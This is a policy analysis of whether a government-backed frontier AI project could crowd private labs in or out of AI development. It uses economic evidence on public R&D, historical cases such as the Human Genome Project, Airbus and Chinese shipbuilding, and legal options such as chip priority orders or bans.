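*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) explains crowding in and out with a simple model of a company that ranks possible research projects by expected return. The company funds projects from the top down until the next one would earn less than the money costs. Public research can raise the returns on projects further down the list, so the company pays for more of them.

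A government contract can draw in private investment by training a company's staff or paying for equipment the company can reuse. It can also show that the government will want to buy the finished product. Published results from public laboratories can help companies that have no contract. In AI, a public project might publish a better training method, or its engineers might leave after a few years to start companies.

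In the same model, a contract can reduce private spending. A company may use public money for research it would otherwise have paid for itself. Other companies may give up because they expect the contractor to reach the market first or the government to share the results with everyone. MacAskill's plan would risk both problems. A lab hired to train the project's model would save on its own training, while the labs not hired would face a competitor with public money.

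The European Commission argues most directly that public projects can draw in private investment. It says its AI gigafactories are meant to "de-risk and crowd in private investment", and that steady demand for computing will encourage European companies to design AI chips and eventually make them. This is plausible for a data center that private investors partly own and where governments promise to buy some of the computing time. Mistral could rent chips there without facing a new competitor. A public model that took Mistral's customers could instead drive private investment out.

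The gigafactory plan relies on about €20 billion of private money, but winning bidders might have spent some of it on European data centers anyway. Only spending that would not have happened without the program counts as crowding in.

### What studies of public research have found

David and colleagues reviewed 35 years of research and compared 33 sets of results. Two thirds showed public money adding to private research spending or accompanying a rise in it, and one third showed public money replacing private spending. Among studies of individual companies or parts of them, 9 of 19 showed replacement. Public money was linked to higher private spending in 10 of the 12 results from outside the United States, compared with 12 of the 21 that used only American data.

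They draw no general conclusion from these counts, because the studies covered very different programs and often could not show whether public funding had affected private investment. A promising new technology, for instance, might attract both government and company money even if neither affected the other.

One study in their review suggests that companies react more strongly to cuts in public funding than to increases. Mansfield and Switzer interviewed research executives at 25 American companies about government-funded energy research. An extra dollar of public money led the companies to spend six cents more of their own over two years. Taking away a dollar led them to spend 25 cents less over two years and another 19 cents less in the third year. A public project that collapsed after a few years might therefore leave private partners spending less than before it began.

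Newer work isolates cause and effect better. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) uses data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French companies. It focuses on changes in defense research spending, which governments often make for military or political reasons rather than because an industry looks promising. A 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by 5 to 6 percent.

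They also found that public funding in one country raised private research in the same industry elsewhere. If that held for AI, a project run by the United States and its allies might lead Chinese labs to spend more.

Medical research shows the benefit of published results. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) studied grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH's rigid rules for reviewing applications give some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise, so the study could measure the effect of the extra money. Each additional $10 million led to a net increase of 2.3 patents by private companies.

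This kind of benefit can take years to arrive. David and colleagues cite Toole's study of the American drug industry, in which 1 percent more public basic research led to about 0.5 percent more private research, but only after six to eight years. By comparison, frontier labs have recently replaced their leading models every few months.

The evidence applies best to a project that publishes research and leaves the products to companies. The NIH does not compete with drug companies such as Pfizer to sell drugs, and EFAI, the planned European laboratory, would have roughly the same relationship to AI companies. These studies barely cover direct competition with companies, which a project would be engaged in if it trained its own frontier model and offered it to Anthropic's customers.

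The project would also be too large for Moretti and colleagues' percentages to be a useful guide. The researchers measured changes in existing programs, whereas this project would raise government spending on training frontier models from almost nothing to $45 billion a year, the estimate of OpenAI's research budget.

Scarcity also makes spending figures less meaningful. Suppose public funding led private labs to spend 5.5 percent more, but competition raised the price of researchers and chips by 6 percent. The labs would spend more but do slightly less research. Investors would see crowding in, even though the public project would gain a little on its rivals.

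### How the labs might respond in advance

A closer parallel is a city that sets up its own cable television company. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American cable companies were rebuilding their networks to carry data in both directions. Seamans (2012), in *Fighting City Hall*, compared more than 3,000 local systems and found that companies upgraded faster where the city might enter the market. They also responded more strongly to a possible public competitor than to a possible private one. But they were then slower to sell the new services the upgrades made possible, which suggests they upgraded mainly to keep the city out.

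An earlier version, Seamans' *Entry Deterrence and New Technology Deployment in Cable TV Markets*, put the difference at 20 percent where the city already owned an electric utility and so could enter the cable market more easily. The difference disappeared where state law restricted the city, which strengthens the case that the threat of competition caused it. A related paper, Seamans (2008), found evidence that cable companies also used their prices to deter cities with utilities from entering.

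AI labs could do much the same. After governments announced a project, the labs might order more chips, train larger models, cut prices and sign customers to long contracts before it opened. Legislators might then ask why they should pay for a public model when private ones were already good and cheap. The threat of a public project would have drawn in private investment, but governments might never build it.

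Even a modest acceleration would matter. Suppose governments plan for private training runs to grow fivefold a year during the two years it takes to build the project's cluster, or 25-fold in total. If the labs scale up 20 percent faster, the growth is

5²·⁴ ≈ 48-fold.

A public run designed to be three times larger than the biggest private one would end up only about 1.6 times larger, and its lead would be about three months instead of eight. The 20 percent figure comes from cable television and may be wrong for AI, where a shortage of chips would limit any acceleration. But a faster private race would be a serious drawback for people who want a public project so that AI development can slow down, and the race could speed up years before the project had a model.

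A possible ban would affect investors differently. If a ban has probability *b* of arriving before the lab can sell its new model, the expected profit falls to (1 − *b*) of what it was. In the example with a six-month lag, a 17 percent chance of a ban would stop the investment, while a lab at the frontier would continue until the chance reached about 39 percent. Demand for Anthropic's shares in November 2026 suggests that investors thought a ban without compensation was unlikely.

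If governments banned new frontier training from a known date but let companies keep selling existing models, each lab would want to finish the largest model it could before then. An uncertain date would discourage that rush, but also any spending that takes years to pay off. If the chance of a ban were 10 percent each year, the chance of six years without one would be only 53 percent. Data centers could still run existing models after a ban, so their owners would not lose everything. But a chipmaker might still delay building a new factory, and the public project would need that factory's chips too.

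## Have public projects displaced private rivals before?

The Human Genome Project drove a private company, Celera, out of selling genome data by giving away much the same data. Among other state-backed efforts, Airbus took more than 30 years to overtake Boeing, China paid heavily for its share of world shipbuilding, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project displaced nobody. No government in these four cases banned the established private firms from competing.

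### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The human genome is the full sequence of human DNA, about three billion chemical letters long. In 1990 an international group of public laboratories began reading it, aiming to finish by 2005. NHGRI, the institute that led much of the American work, puts the total cost at roughly $3 billion. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter announced a company, later named Celera, that planned to finish within three years for about $300 million.

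The announcement threatened the public project's funding before Celera had sequenced any of the genome. Some critics wanted Congress to stop paying for the project, and a House committee held a hearing on whether the public work was redundant. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data policy, the public project's leaders argued that Celera would leave gaps in the sequence and restrict access to it. A public AI project that kept its model secret could not use the argument about access.

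The project then sped up. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, increased its funding, and the project's leaders concentrated the work in five centers and bought the same new machines as Celera. They moved the planned completion date up to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001. Figures in the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* show that American spending rose by 30 percent between 1998 and 2001 and totaled $1.37 billion over the four years. That is more than four times Celera's planned cost, though the money also paid for work other than sequencing.

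Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, and the public laboratories finished in April 2003.

### How free data undercut Celera

Since 1996, the public laboratories had followed a rule to post new sequence online within 24 hours. Celera planned to release data every three months and charge for fuller access. When the public side objected, Venter replied that quarterly "is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

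The rule hurt Celera by making patents harder to get. Nobody could claim to have discovered a sequence that was already public unless they had also worked out what it did. The rule also left Celera with little that customers could not get elsewhere. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, counts 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001, or 6 percent of the known total. By 2003 the public project had sequenced all of them too.

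Drug companies still paid Celera $5–15 million a year, and universities paid $7,500–15,000 per laboratory. They knew the data would soon be free but did not want to wait. *Dueling Databases* (Agres) reports that Celera made hundreds of millions of dollars this way. But customers did not renew, and GRAIN's *Celera to quit selling genome information* puts the expected revenue for the final year at only $29–32 million. Celera put its data in the public domain in July 2005 (Kling 2005, *Where the future went*). Few other companies were still trying to sell genetic data by then, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data*. Celera survived by moving into medical products.

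So the public project displaced Celera seven years after the company was founded and two years after the free version was completed. It succeeded because a correct genome sequence stays correct, which meant Celera could not win its customers back with a better one the next year. But a private AI lab facing a free public model could release a better model within months.

The public side also had to enforce open release on its own members. Germany had let its scientists keep data confidential for up to six months, and had promised a group of its companies three months of early access after that. American officials warned that this would put Germany outside the project, and by 1998 the German government had dropped the policy for its sequencing laboratories. It later said it could not trace any patents to the arrangement. Members of a joint AI project would have much more to gain from giving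 their own companies early access.

### How Celera used the public data

Celera built its draft genome partly from sequence data that the public laboratories gave away. Both sides broke DNA into short random pieces, read them, and had a computer join the pieces that overlapped. The public laboratories first divided the genome into large sections whose positions they knew, while Celera broke up the whole genome at once.

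Because the pieces are random, a laboratory reads some letters many times and misses others. If it reads each letter *c* times on average, the share it misses is about

*e*^(−*c*).

Reading a genome in random pieces misses 13.5 percent of the letters if each is read twice on average, and 0.7 percent if each is read five times. Venter had based his forecast on ten reads per letter, but Celera averaged only 5.1. It filled in with public data, which it cut into evenly spaced pieces that each overlapped the next by half, so that they covered every letter of that data twice.

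Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three leaders of the public project, argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that these evenly spaced pieces preserved the public project's assembly. They tested the idea on one finished chromosome. Half of the sequence rejoined into stretches of at least 421,000 letters when the pieces were evenly spaced, compared with roughly 2,000 when the same number of pieces were random.

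Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* that most of the public data was much rougher than a finished chromosome. In their own test, which used different software, evenly spaced pieces of the same chromosome gave a figure of about 2.5 million letters. When they allowed for reading errors and used the public data for the whole genome, the figure fell to 6,800. They said that Celera's own data had put the pieces in order. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004) later described an assembly that Celera had made in 2001 from its own readings. Celera could probably have produced a usable genome alone, but the public data let it publish after about half as much reading as Venter had assumed. The daily release of public data therefore improved Celera's product, but it also destroyed the market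 for that product.

### What Celera's restrictions cost

Academics could use Celera's data free for noncommercial research, but companies had to negotiate a license to develop products from it. Williams compared the genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001 with those the public project sequenced that year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

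The raw gap exaggerates the effect, because the public project had started with genes already linked to disease. Williams therefore also tracked the same genes before and after they became public, and compared Celera genes released in 2002 with those released in 2003. She concluded that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. Scientists' knowledge of the 2003 genes stayed about a year behind their knowledge of the 2002 genes for the rest of the decade.

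She does not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera, since its entry may have caused the whole genome to be sequenced sooner. But her results suggest that a public AI project that withheld its model to protect a lead could slow outside research, even if it released the model a year or two later.

### Airbus

Airbus is the best example of several governments building a commercial challenger together. France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to start it, and Spain and Britain joined in the 1970s. Its first aircraft, the A300, entered service in 1974. Airlines could still buy American aircraft, although two early customers, Air France and Lufthansa, were state-controlled.

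The governments helped mainly through launch aid, a loan toward the cost of developing a new aircraft. The manufacturer repays it from sales, so unlike an ordinary loan, it doesn't have to be repaid in full if the aircraft sells poorly. Suppose the governments lend $3 billion and collect $5 million on each of the first 900 aircraft. If Airbus sells all 900, they get back $4.5 billion. If it sells 250, they get back $1.25 billion and lose the other $1.75 billion.

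In 1990 the consultancy Gellman Research Associates, working for the US Department of Commerce, estimated government support for Airbus at $13.5 billion, or about $26 billion at commercial interest rates. The World Trade Organization later found that Boeing had lost sales because of launch aid to Airbus, and the American government valued the subsidized financing at $18 billion. The organization also found that Boeing had received improper American subsidies, so Airbus's main rival also had some public funding.

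Airbus needed patient owners. In the mid-1970s it went about 16 months with almost no orders. It then lent four A300s to the American airline Eastern for six months, and Eastern bought 23. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003 (305 to 281), 34 years after its founding agreement.

Economists have estimated Airbus's effect on its rivals mostly by simulating the market with and without it. Baldwin and Krugman (1988) studied the A300's competition with Boeing's 767. They found that Airbus reduced Boeing's profits and lowered prices for airlines, but that the A300 did not earn back its cost. Neven and Seabright (1995) covered more of the Airbus range and expected Airbus to earn a positive return, largely at the expense of Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, the other big American manufacturer. Irwin and Pavcnik (2004) estimated that aircraft prices rose by 3.7 percent after a 1992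 agreement limited American and European subsidies.

McDonnell Douglas agreed to merge with Boeing in 1996, partly because Airbus, which was backed by public money, had taken many of its potential customers. McDonnell Douglas had also spent too little on new aircraft. Boeing, the stronger of the two American rivals, still shares the airliner market with Airbus.

### The Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry tried to choose the computer industry's next direction. Its ten-year Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that used many processors at once to run programs written as logical rules. Such a program can work out everyone's grandparents from a list of parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The planners hoped these computers would translate languages and give expert advice.

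The Japanese government spent about ¥54 billion, often converted to $400 million, and eight Japanese electronics companies lent researchers. IBM alone was then spending about $3 billion a year on research and development, so the project's average annual budget was little more than 1 percent of IBM's. The project had no exclusive technology and no product to sell.

The engineers built much of what they had promised, including machines with hundreds of processors and software to run them. But hardly anyone wanted the results by 1992. General-purpose processors had become about 50 percent faster every year since the mid-1980s, or

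1.5⁶ ≈ 11 times

faster in the project's last six years. Customers could run similar programs on ordinary computers that cost less and did other work as well.

The project had also committed early to logical rules. Writing enough rules by hand proved slow and expensive, and the resulting programs failed on cases their programmers had not foreseen. Demand for such systems collapsed in the late 1980s, and AI researchers increasingly turned to programs that learn from data. The companies that had lent staff still made their money from conventional computers, so they had little reason to turn the prototypes into products. The ministry eventually offered the software for free, but few people adopted it.

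Its clearest effect on foreign rivals was to frighten them into spending more. American companies formed a research consortium, the Pentagon planned a computing program of about $1 billion, and Britain and the European Community started their own programs.

### Chinese shipbuilding

China subsidized its whole shipbuilding industry, both state-owned and private yards, to take sales from foreign yards. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimate that the subsidies came to RMB 624 billion ($91 billion) between 2006 and 2013, or 46 percent of the shipbuilders' revenue. The government did not publish the amounts, so the paper infers them from changes in the yards' costs after the policy began.

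Chinese government support for shipbuilders raised the country's share of the world market by an estimated 42 percent. About 70 percent of the extra output replaced ships that other countries would have built. South Korea's share fell from 48 to 39 percent and Japan's from 23 to 20 percent, but both kept building ships.

| Estimated effect, 2006–2013 | RMB billion |
|---|---|
| Subsidies | 624 |
| Extra gross profit for Chinese yards | 153 |
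| Lost profit for South Korean and Japanese yards | 144 |
| Gain to the world's shipowners from cheaper ships | 290 |

Chinese shipowners received only a small part of the last gain. When Barwick and colleagues extended the simulation to 2050, the shipyards' extra net profit came to 18 percent of the subsidies. They also calculated that the larger fleet cut freight rates by 6 percent and raised China's trade by about $144 billion a year, so the policy may have been worth more to Chinese exporters than to the shipyards.

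More than two thirds of the money helped new yards open, which was the least effective way to spend it. With the subsidies, 143 firms entered, compared with 64 in a simulation without them, and many of the newcomers were small and inefficient. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government stopped new yards from entering and limited priority support to a list of approved firms. By 2020 the number of active yards had fallen by almost half from its 2009 peak.

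China's subsidies would have returned more if they had gone to better firms. Subsidizing only the 56 most profitable shipyards after 2013 would have returned 71 percent of the cost, compared with 37 percent for subsidizing all of them. But only 31 of those 56 were on the government's list, which favored state-owned companies. Because yards were idle and expansion was cheap during the slump of 2009–2013, subsidies then would have returned 70 percent, compared with 38 percent in the preceding boom, but China paid out 90 percent of the money during the boom.

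Governments in Europe, then Japan, then South Korea ran national shipbuilding programs. *Industrial Policy*, by Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, describes their success as mixed.

### How frontier AI compares

| Contest | Public money | Technical change | Exclusive inputs | Sold to customers | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | More than four times Celera's planned cost | Fast, with a fixed goal | None | No, given away | 13 years |
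| Airbus | Most of the cost of developing early models | Slow | None | Yes | 34 years to pass Boeing |
| Fifth Generation | About 1% of IBM's research budget | Fast | None | No | 10 years |
| Chinese shipbuilding | 46% of the yards' revenue | Slow | Cheap steel, land and credit for Chinese yards | Yes | More than a decade |
| Public AI project | From about 1% to several times OpenAI's research budget | Very fast, no fixed goal | Possible, through priority for chips | Undecided | Depends on its founding treaty |

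Whether a public AI project would outspend its private rivals depends on the proposal. MacAskill's would, as the Human Genome Project did. EFAI, the planned European laboratory, looks more like Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, its private pledges and the computing time under study are worth about $435 million a year, or about 1 percent of OpenAI's estimated research budget for 2026. EFAI could also back the wrong methods, as the Japanese ministry did.

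Frontier AI compares least favorably with the earlier cases on the pace of technical change. Airbus still sells updated versions of the A320, which entered service in 1988, so an aircraft that arrives late can still earn money for decades and repay its launch aid. Leading AI models now hold first place for weeks. Processors took six years to become 11 times as fast and overtake the Japanese machines, while frontier training runs grow by that much in about 18 months.

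A public AI project could gain a much larger advantage from exclusive inputs than any of the four earlier public projects did. China's cheap steel and credit helped its own yards but did not stop South Korean yards from buying steel. Airbus bought engines from General Electric, which also supplied its American rivals, and the public genome laboratories used the same machines as Celera. But an American rated order for Nvidia's chips, which Nvidia would have to fill before its ordinary orders, would delay deliveries to private labs. The four contests therefore give no evidence on how well restricting rivals' inputs would work.

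Airbus and the Chinese yards took business directly from their rivals by selling their products. The genome project took business from its rivals by giving its product away, but it had to produce a complete sequence only once. A public AI project that released its models free would have to match the private labs again with each new model. If it sold its models instead, they might be slightly worse than the private ones, and it would have to find customers for them, as Airbus did by lending aircraft to Eastern.

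Governments can choose to be patient, and a treaty with fixed contributions would help. But waiting is more expensive in AI than in aircraft. Boeing's aircraft hardly changed during the 16 months when Airbus had almost no orders. If private training runs grew fivefold each year, they would become more than eight times larger in the same period, and the public project would need the money to keep up before it had any customers.

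## Can it displace the labs without a legal mandate?

A public project with first claim on new chips could push some private labs out of frontier training even if such training stayed legal. Pushing all of them out would probably take a ban, or enough control over chips to have the same effect. The table compares four routes, starting with the least restrictive.

| Route | Yearly cost to governments | Speed | Legal basis | Likely result |
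|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | $45 billion to match OpenAI's research, up to $450 billion for ten times as much | About two years to a competitive model | Ordinary budgets | Parity or a short lead, with the labs still training |
| Preferential access to chips, power and data | About the same | Perhaps some months faster | Rated orders and permits in the United States, weaker powers elsewhere | A slightly longer lead, and some independent labs may quit |
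| Exclusive access | Up to about $1.7 trillion | Labs fall behind over a year or two | A disputed reading of American law, plus help from allies | Most labs in member countries leave the frontier |
| Outright ban | Little, unless governments compensate the labs | Immediate once in force, but slow to pass | New laws in every member country | Labs in member countries stop and others continue |

### How far competition and priority could go

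By the earlier estimates, a training run three times larger than the biggest private one gives the project an eight-month lead, just short of the 9.5 months at which a lab with Anthropic's finances would stop training. Rated orders would stretch the lead to about nine months. The lab would then expect about $24 billion from its next model, against a cost of $23 billion. Now suppose the project's orders also raise chip prices by a quarter. Serving customers becomes more expensive, so the $45 billion a leading lab would have left after running costs falls to $42.5 billion. The lab nine months behind can expect

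0.95⁹ × $42.5 billion / 1.2 ≈ $22 billion, against a cost of $26 billion.

A large public training run, priority for chips and higher prices could together drive out an independent lab, even if the lab were still legally allowed to train. But the margin is thin and depends on the guess that each month of lag costs the lab 5 percent of its sales. Google DeepMind would be much harder to drive out because it has Alphabet's own chips and search business behind it. Priority for electricity and data would add less, because private developers already get much of the same help.

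### Who thinks a mandate is necessary

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis want to ban the largest private training runs for safety reasons. In their MAGIC proposal, they assume that testing a finished model is too late, because a dangerous ability may appear during training. Governments would therefore have to watch all advanced training as it happened, which they could do only if it took place in one facility. They suggest that private training runs above one computation limit should need close national oversight, and that runs above a second, higher limit should be illegal. Scientists who left the facility could not work on similar projects elsewhere.

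They would lower the limits as methods improved. If methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3.5 a year, as Mertens and colleagues estimate, a limit meant to hold private models at today's level of ability would have to fall about twelvefold every two years.

In his Forethought note, MacAskill suggests that, besides larger training runs and a ban among members, supplier countries might guarantee to sell the most advanced chips only to the project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes the narrower idea of restricting only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research and development, in the hope that industry would then cooperate. But a model that writes software well also helps with AI research, so even this narrower limit could cover one of the labs' best-selling products.

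Belfield wants to avoid both a ban and nationalization. He argues that buying the companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars, and that seizing them would bring lawsuits and political opposition. His project would draw the companies in by letting them profit from it, while taking a growing share of the newest chips.

The United States might be able to displace the private labs without a new law. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that if the government used the Defense Production Act to monopolize computing power, it could create a "de-facto ban on frontier training runs outside of a government project". She adds that experts dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expects a successful national project to absorb friendly developers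 and block adversaries, but leaves open how the American government could prohibit projects that refused to comply.

Supporters of "open global investment" would leave AI development to private companies. People and governments around the world could buy shares, and the host country would promise not to seize the business. Supporters argue that this would spread ownership more widely than a nationalized American project, since Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's population. In the version with several companies, no company displaces the others. In the version with one company, even a private monopoly might need the state's help to get rid of its rivals. Governments could waive antitrust rules to let the company buy them, and restrict their access to chips.

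Other critics consider a joint lab a distraction. They expect a new public lab to remain two or three generations behind unless the leading companies pause, and they think a merger of those companies is unrealistic. They would start with a treaty that sets limits no developer may cross, then create an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Private labs could keep training within the limits. If the main goal is to prevent dangerous training, this is more direct than building a competitor, and any ban would need inspectors anyway. But an inspectorate would not give governments a model of their own or any bargaining power as customers.

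### Does exclusive supply differ from a ban?

A government that can stop Nvidia from selling chips to OpenAI can presumably also order OpenAI to stop training. Either step would require power over companies on its territory, anger the same people and force the same labs out of frontier development. On this argument, exclusive supply achieves nothing more than a ban would, and calling it "exclusive supply" is less honest.

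The American president may already have the power to redirect chips. But no federal agency can restrict frontier AI at the development stage, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), so a ban would need an act of Congress. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Wiblin thinks some AI bill could probably reach 60 votes, since AI divides the parties less than most issues, but President Trump opposes binding regulation.

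A president can issue rated orders without any such vote, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act. But this difference may not matter much for the next two years. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump has rejected calls to slow AI down, citing competition with China. He would therefore have little reason to deprive American labs of chips.

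The chip supply is also easier to police than training. Belfield notes that only one to three companies carry out many steps in the AI chip supply chain, while every item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A lab can't secretly build a factory to rival TSMC's. Enforcing a ban on training is harder because inspectors have to know what large data centers are computing, and a lab might disguise a training run as work for customers.

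Governments can also tighten the chip supply gradually. They could reserve 12 percent of new chips for the project in one year and 40 percent in the next, and release them if the project did badly. A limit on training runs can change gradually too, but it bans some runs from the first day.

These replies are convincing for partial control of advanced chips but weaker for exclusive control, because companies use the same chips to run models for customers. If the project were the only buyer allowed, it would have to buy enough chips for every hospital, bank and software company that uses AI. DIGITIMES expects the industry to ship 26 million accelerators in 2027. At the cost per chip in Juijn and colleagues' budget, which includes buildings and networking, buying them all would cost about $1.7 trillion. That is 3.4 percent of the combined GDP of MacAskill's nine founding countries, more than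 four times the Apollo program's peak share of the American economy. The project could recover some of the money by renting out the chips it didn't need.

Governments could spend far less by letting companies buy chips on condition that they don't use them for frontier training, but that condition is a ban and would require the same inspections to enforce. Belfield's plan to pass the project's used chips on to licensed companies would avoid this, though by his timetable the companies would wait one or two years for each generation of chips. A company with enough older chips could still use them for frontier training, so the plan would have to limit how many each company got or accept some competition.

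### Courts, legitimacy and concentrated power

In February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its models on the Pentagon's terms, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Grantham-Philips reports in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that experts said using the act this way would be unprecedented.

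Within days, the administration had apparently dropped the threat. It instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred the whole government from using its products, a step that Lawfare argued went beyond what the law allowed. Anthropic sued on March 9. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists its claims:

- The government gave no reasoned explanation and considered no milder measure.
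- It retaliated against Anthropic for speaking about AI safety.
- It punished the company for lobbying.
- It gave no notice or hearing before agencies began canceling contracts.
- The agencies' later actions were therefore unlawful too.

The suit challenged the designation, so it did not test how far the Defense Production Act reaches. But a lab that lost its chips to a public project could bring several of the same claims, particularly if it had criticized the government.

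A legal challenge's chances of success would depend on what the government had demanded. A rated order under the Defense Production Act for chips the project needed would be hard to challenge. An order meant to keep chips away from OpenAI would be harder to defend, because the act is a way to secure critical supplies for national defense, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*.

Courts can also move quickly. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later, because Congress had given him no such power. A project that had planned its budget and first model around exclusive chips could lose that exclusivity just as quickly. The labs can afford to sue. When Hegseth made his threat, Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat*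 (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion. At its November 30 share price, the company was worth about $1.9 trillion.

Using the act against American companies could also reduce political support for it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that doing so would shatter the bipartisan consensus behind the act. A public project that relied on rated orders would need that consensus every time the act came up for renewal. Some opponents would object to any version of such a project. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats demands for central control as a familiar reaction to each new information technology.

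A president who displaced the labs without a vote on a ban would skip the debate that might make the ban legitimate. Oversight would also be weaker. Belfield accepts that his plan could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, and wants Congress and the courts to supervise it. In addition to the shutdown switches, MacAskill would give each founding government a separate part of the encrypted model, if the technology allows. Allies can insist on such safeguards while negotiating a treaty, but they would have less influence over a president who had already used American law to corner the supply of chips.

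### Labs beyond the project's reach

No law in the member countries would stop Chinese labs. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. If the project displaced every American lab, Chinese labs would become its nearest rivals, and it could pause only for as long as its lead over them lasted.

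The three designs deal with China differently. Hausenloy and colleagues hope China will help sponsor MAGIC, since a global moratorium would fail without it. MacAskill would encourage China to join, partly by leaving Taiwan out of the founding group, and would rely on the cutoff in AI trade if China refused. Belfield would exclude China because of the risk of theft and rely on restricting its access to advanced chips. Wiblin thinks both parties in Congress would probably support stricter export controls, so Belfield's approach may be the easiest to start. But DeepSeek built competitive models despite such controls.

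Chinese labs could also win customers in the member countries. A company unhappy with the public project's prices or rules could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. To prevent this, members would have to ban the use of foreign models as well as the training of domestic ones, and the ban on use would be much harder to enforce.

Friendly countries might resist too. France, which is not among the founding countries MacAskill proposes, would have to restrict Mistral, its leading AI company, to receive the benefits of a project that the United States largely controlled.

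Chips that companies already own are another gap, because the Defense Production Act doesn't let the government take them. Suppose the biggest private run uses about 3.2 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, the project trains a model three times larger, and the private lab can buy no more chips. By training for 270 days, the lab could get 2.7 times as much compute and almost catch up with that model. It could also wait for better methods. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year, the lab can match the project's current model after

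ln 3 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.88 years,

or between 10 and 11 months. Matching a model trained on ten times the compute would take 22 months. When private labs could still buy chips and also benefited from better methods, the corresponding leads were 5 and 10 months. Cutting off new chips would therefore roughly double the project's lead, but the labs would still be training.

Old chips would count for less each year. If the computing power of new chips keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, one year's production will make up about

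1 − 1/2.5 = 60 percent

of all the AI computing power in the world at the end of that year. Labs without new chips could stay fairly close to the frontier for a year or two before falling far behind. A ban that they obeyed would stop them at once.

### Would the labs agree to step aside?

If the labs agreed to leave frontier training to the project, governments would not need to ban them from it or fight them in court. In 2026 several leading labs asked for AI development to slow down. In September, Amodei proposed that industry and democratic governments manage the pace of development together, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI also suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to concentrate on safety, which the company says puts it at a real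 competitive disadvantage.

On November 30, Anthropic said it had delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress.

These decisions show that labs will accept some delay without being forced to. In October, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* had argued that Anthropic's huge computing contracts gave it a strong incentive not to pause at all, but the company paused part of its work anyway. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. But the delay is short. If private training runs grow fivefold a year, rivals' runs grow only about 20 percent in six weeks.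 OpenAI released a new leading model within two months of its September pause.

Neither company has offered to give up frontier training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of unsafe models. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. The law would give governments more power over the labs, but the labs would still build the models.

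OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The labs would agree on the limits among themselves. Diario TI notes that the plan names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the limits. OpenAI also writes that commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, which is an argument against a single public project.

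A lab's support for pacing is weak evidence that it would step aside for a public project. If every lab has to wait 90 days, the labs' ranking stays roughly the same, so a lab can ask for rules on every developer without falling behind its rivals. A lab that stepped aside would lose its main business.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping. It left the details to be settled case by case, but suggested that the other project might need a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A public project would therefore have to be close to building AGI before it could ask OpenAI to keep that promise.

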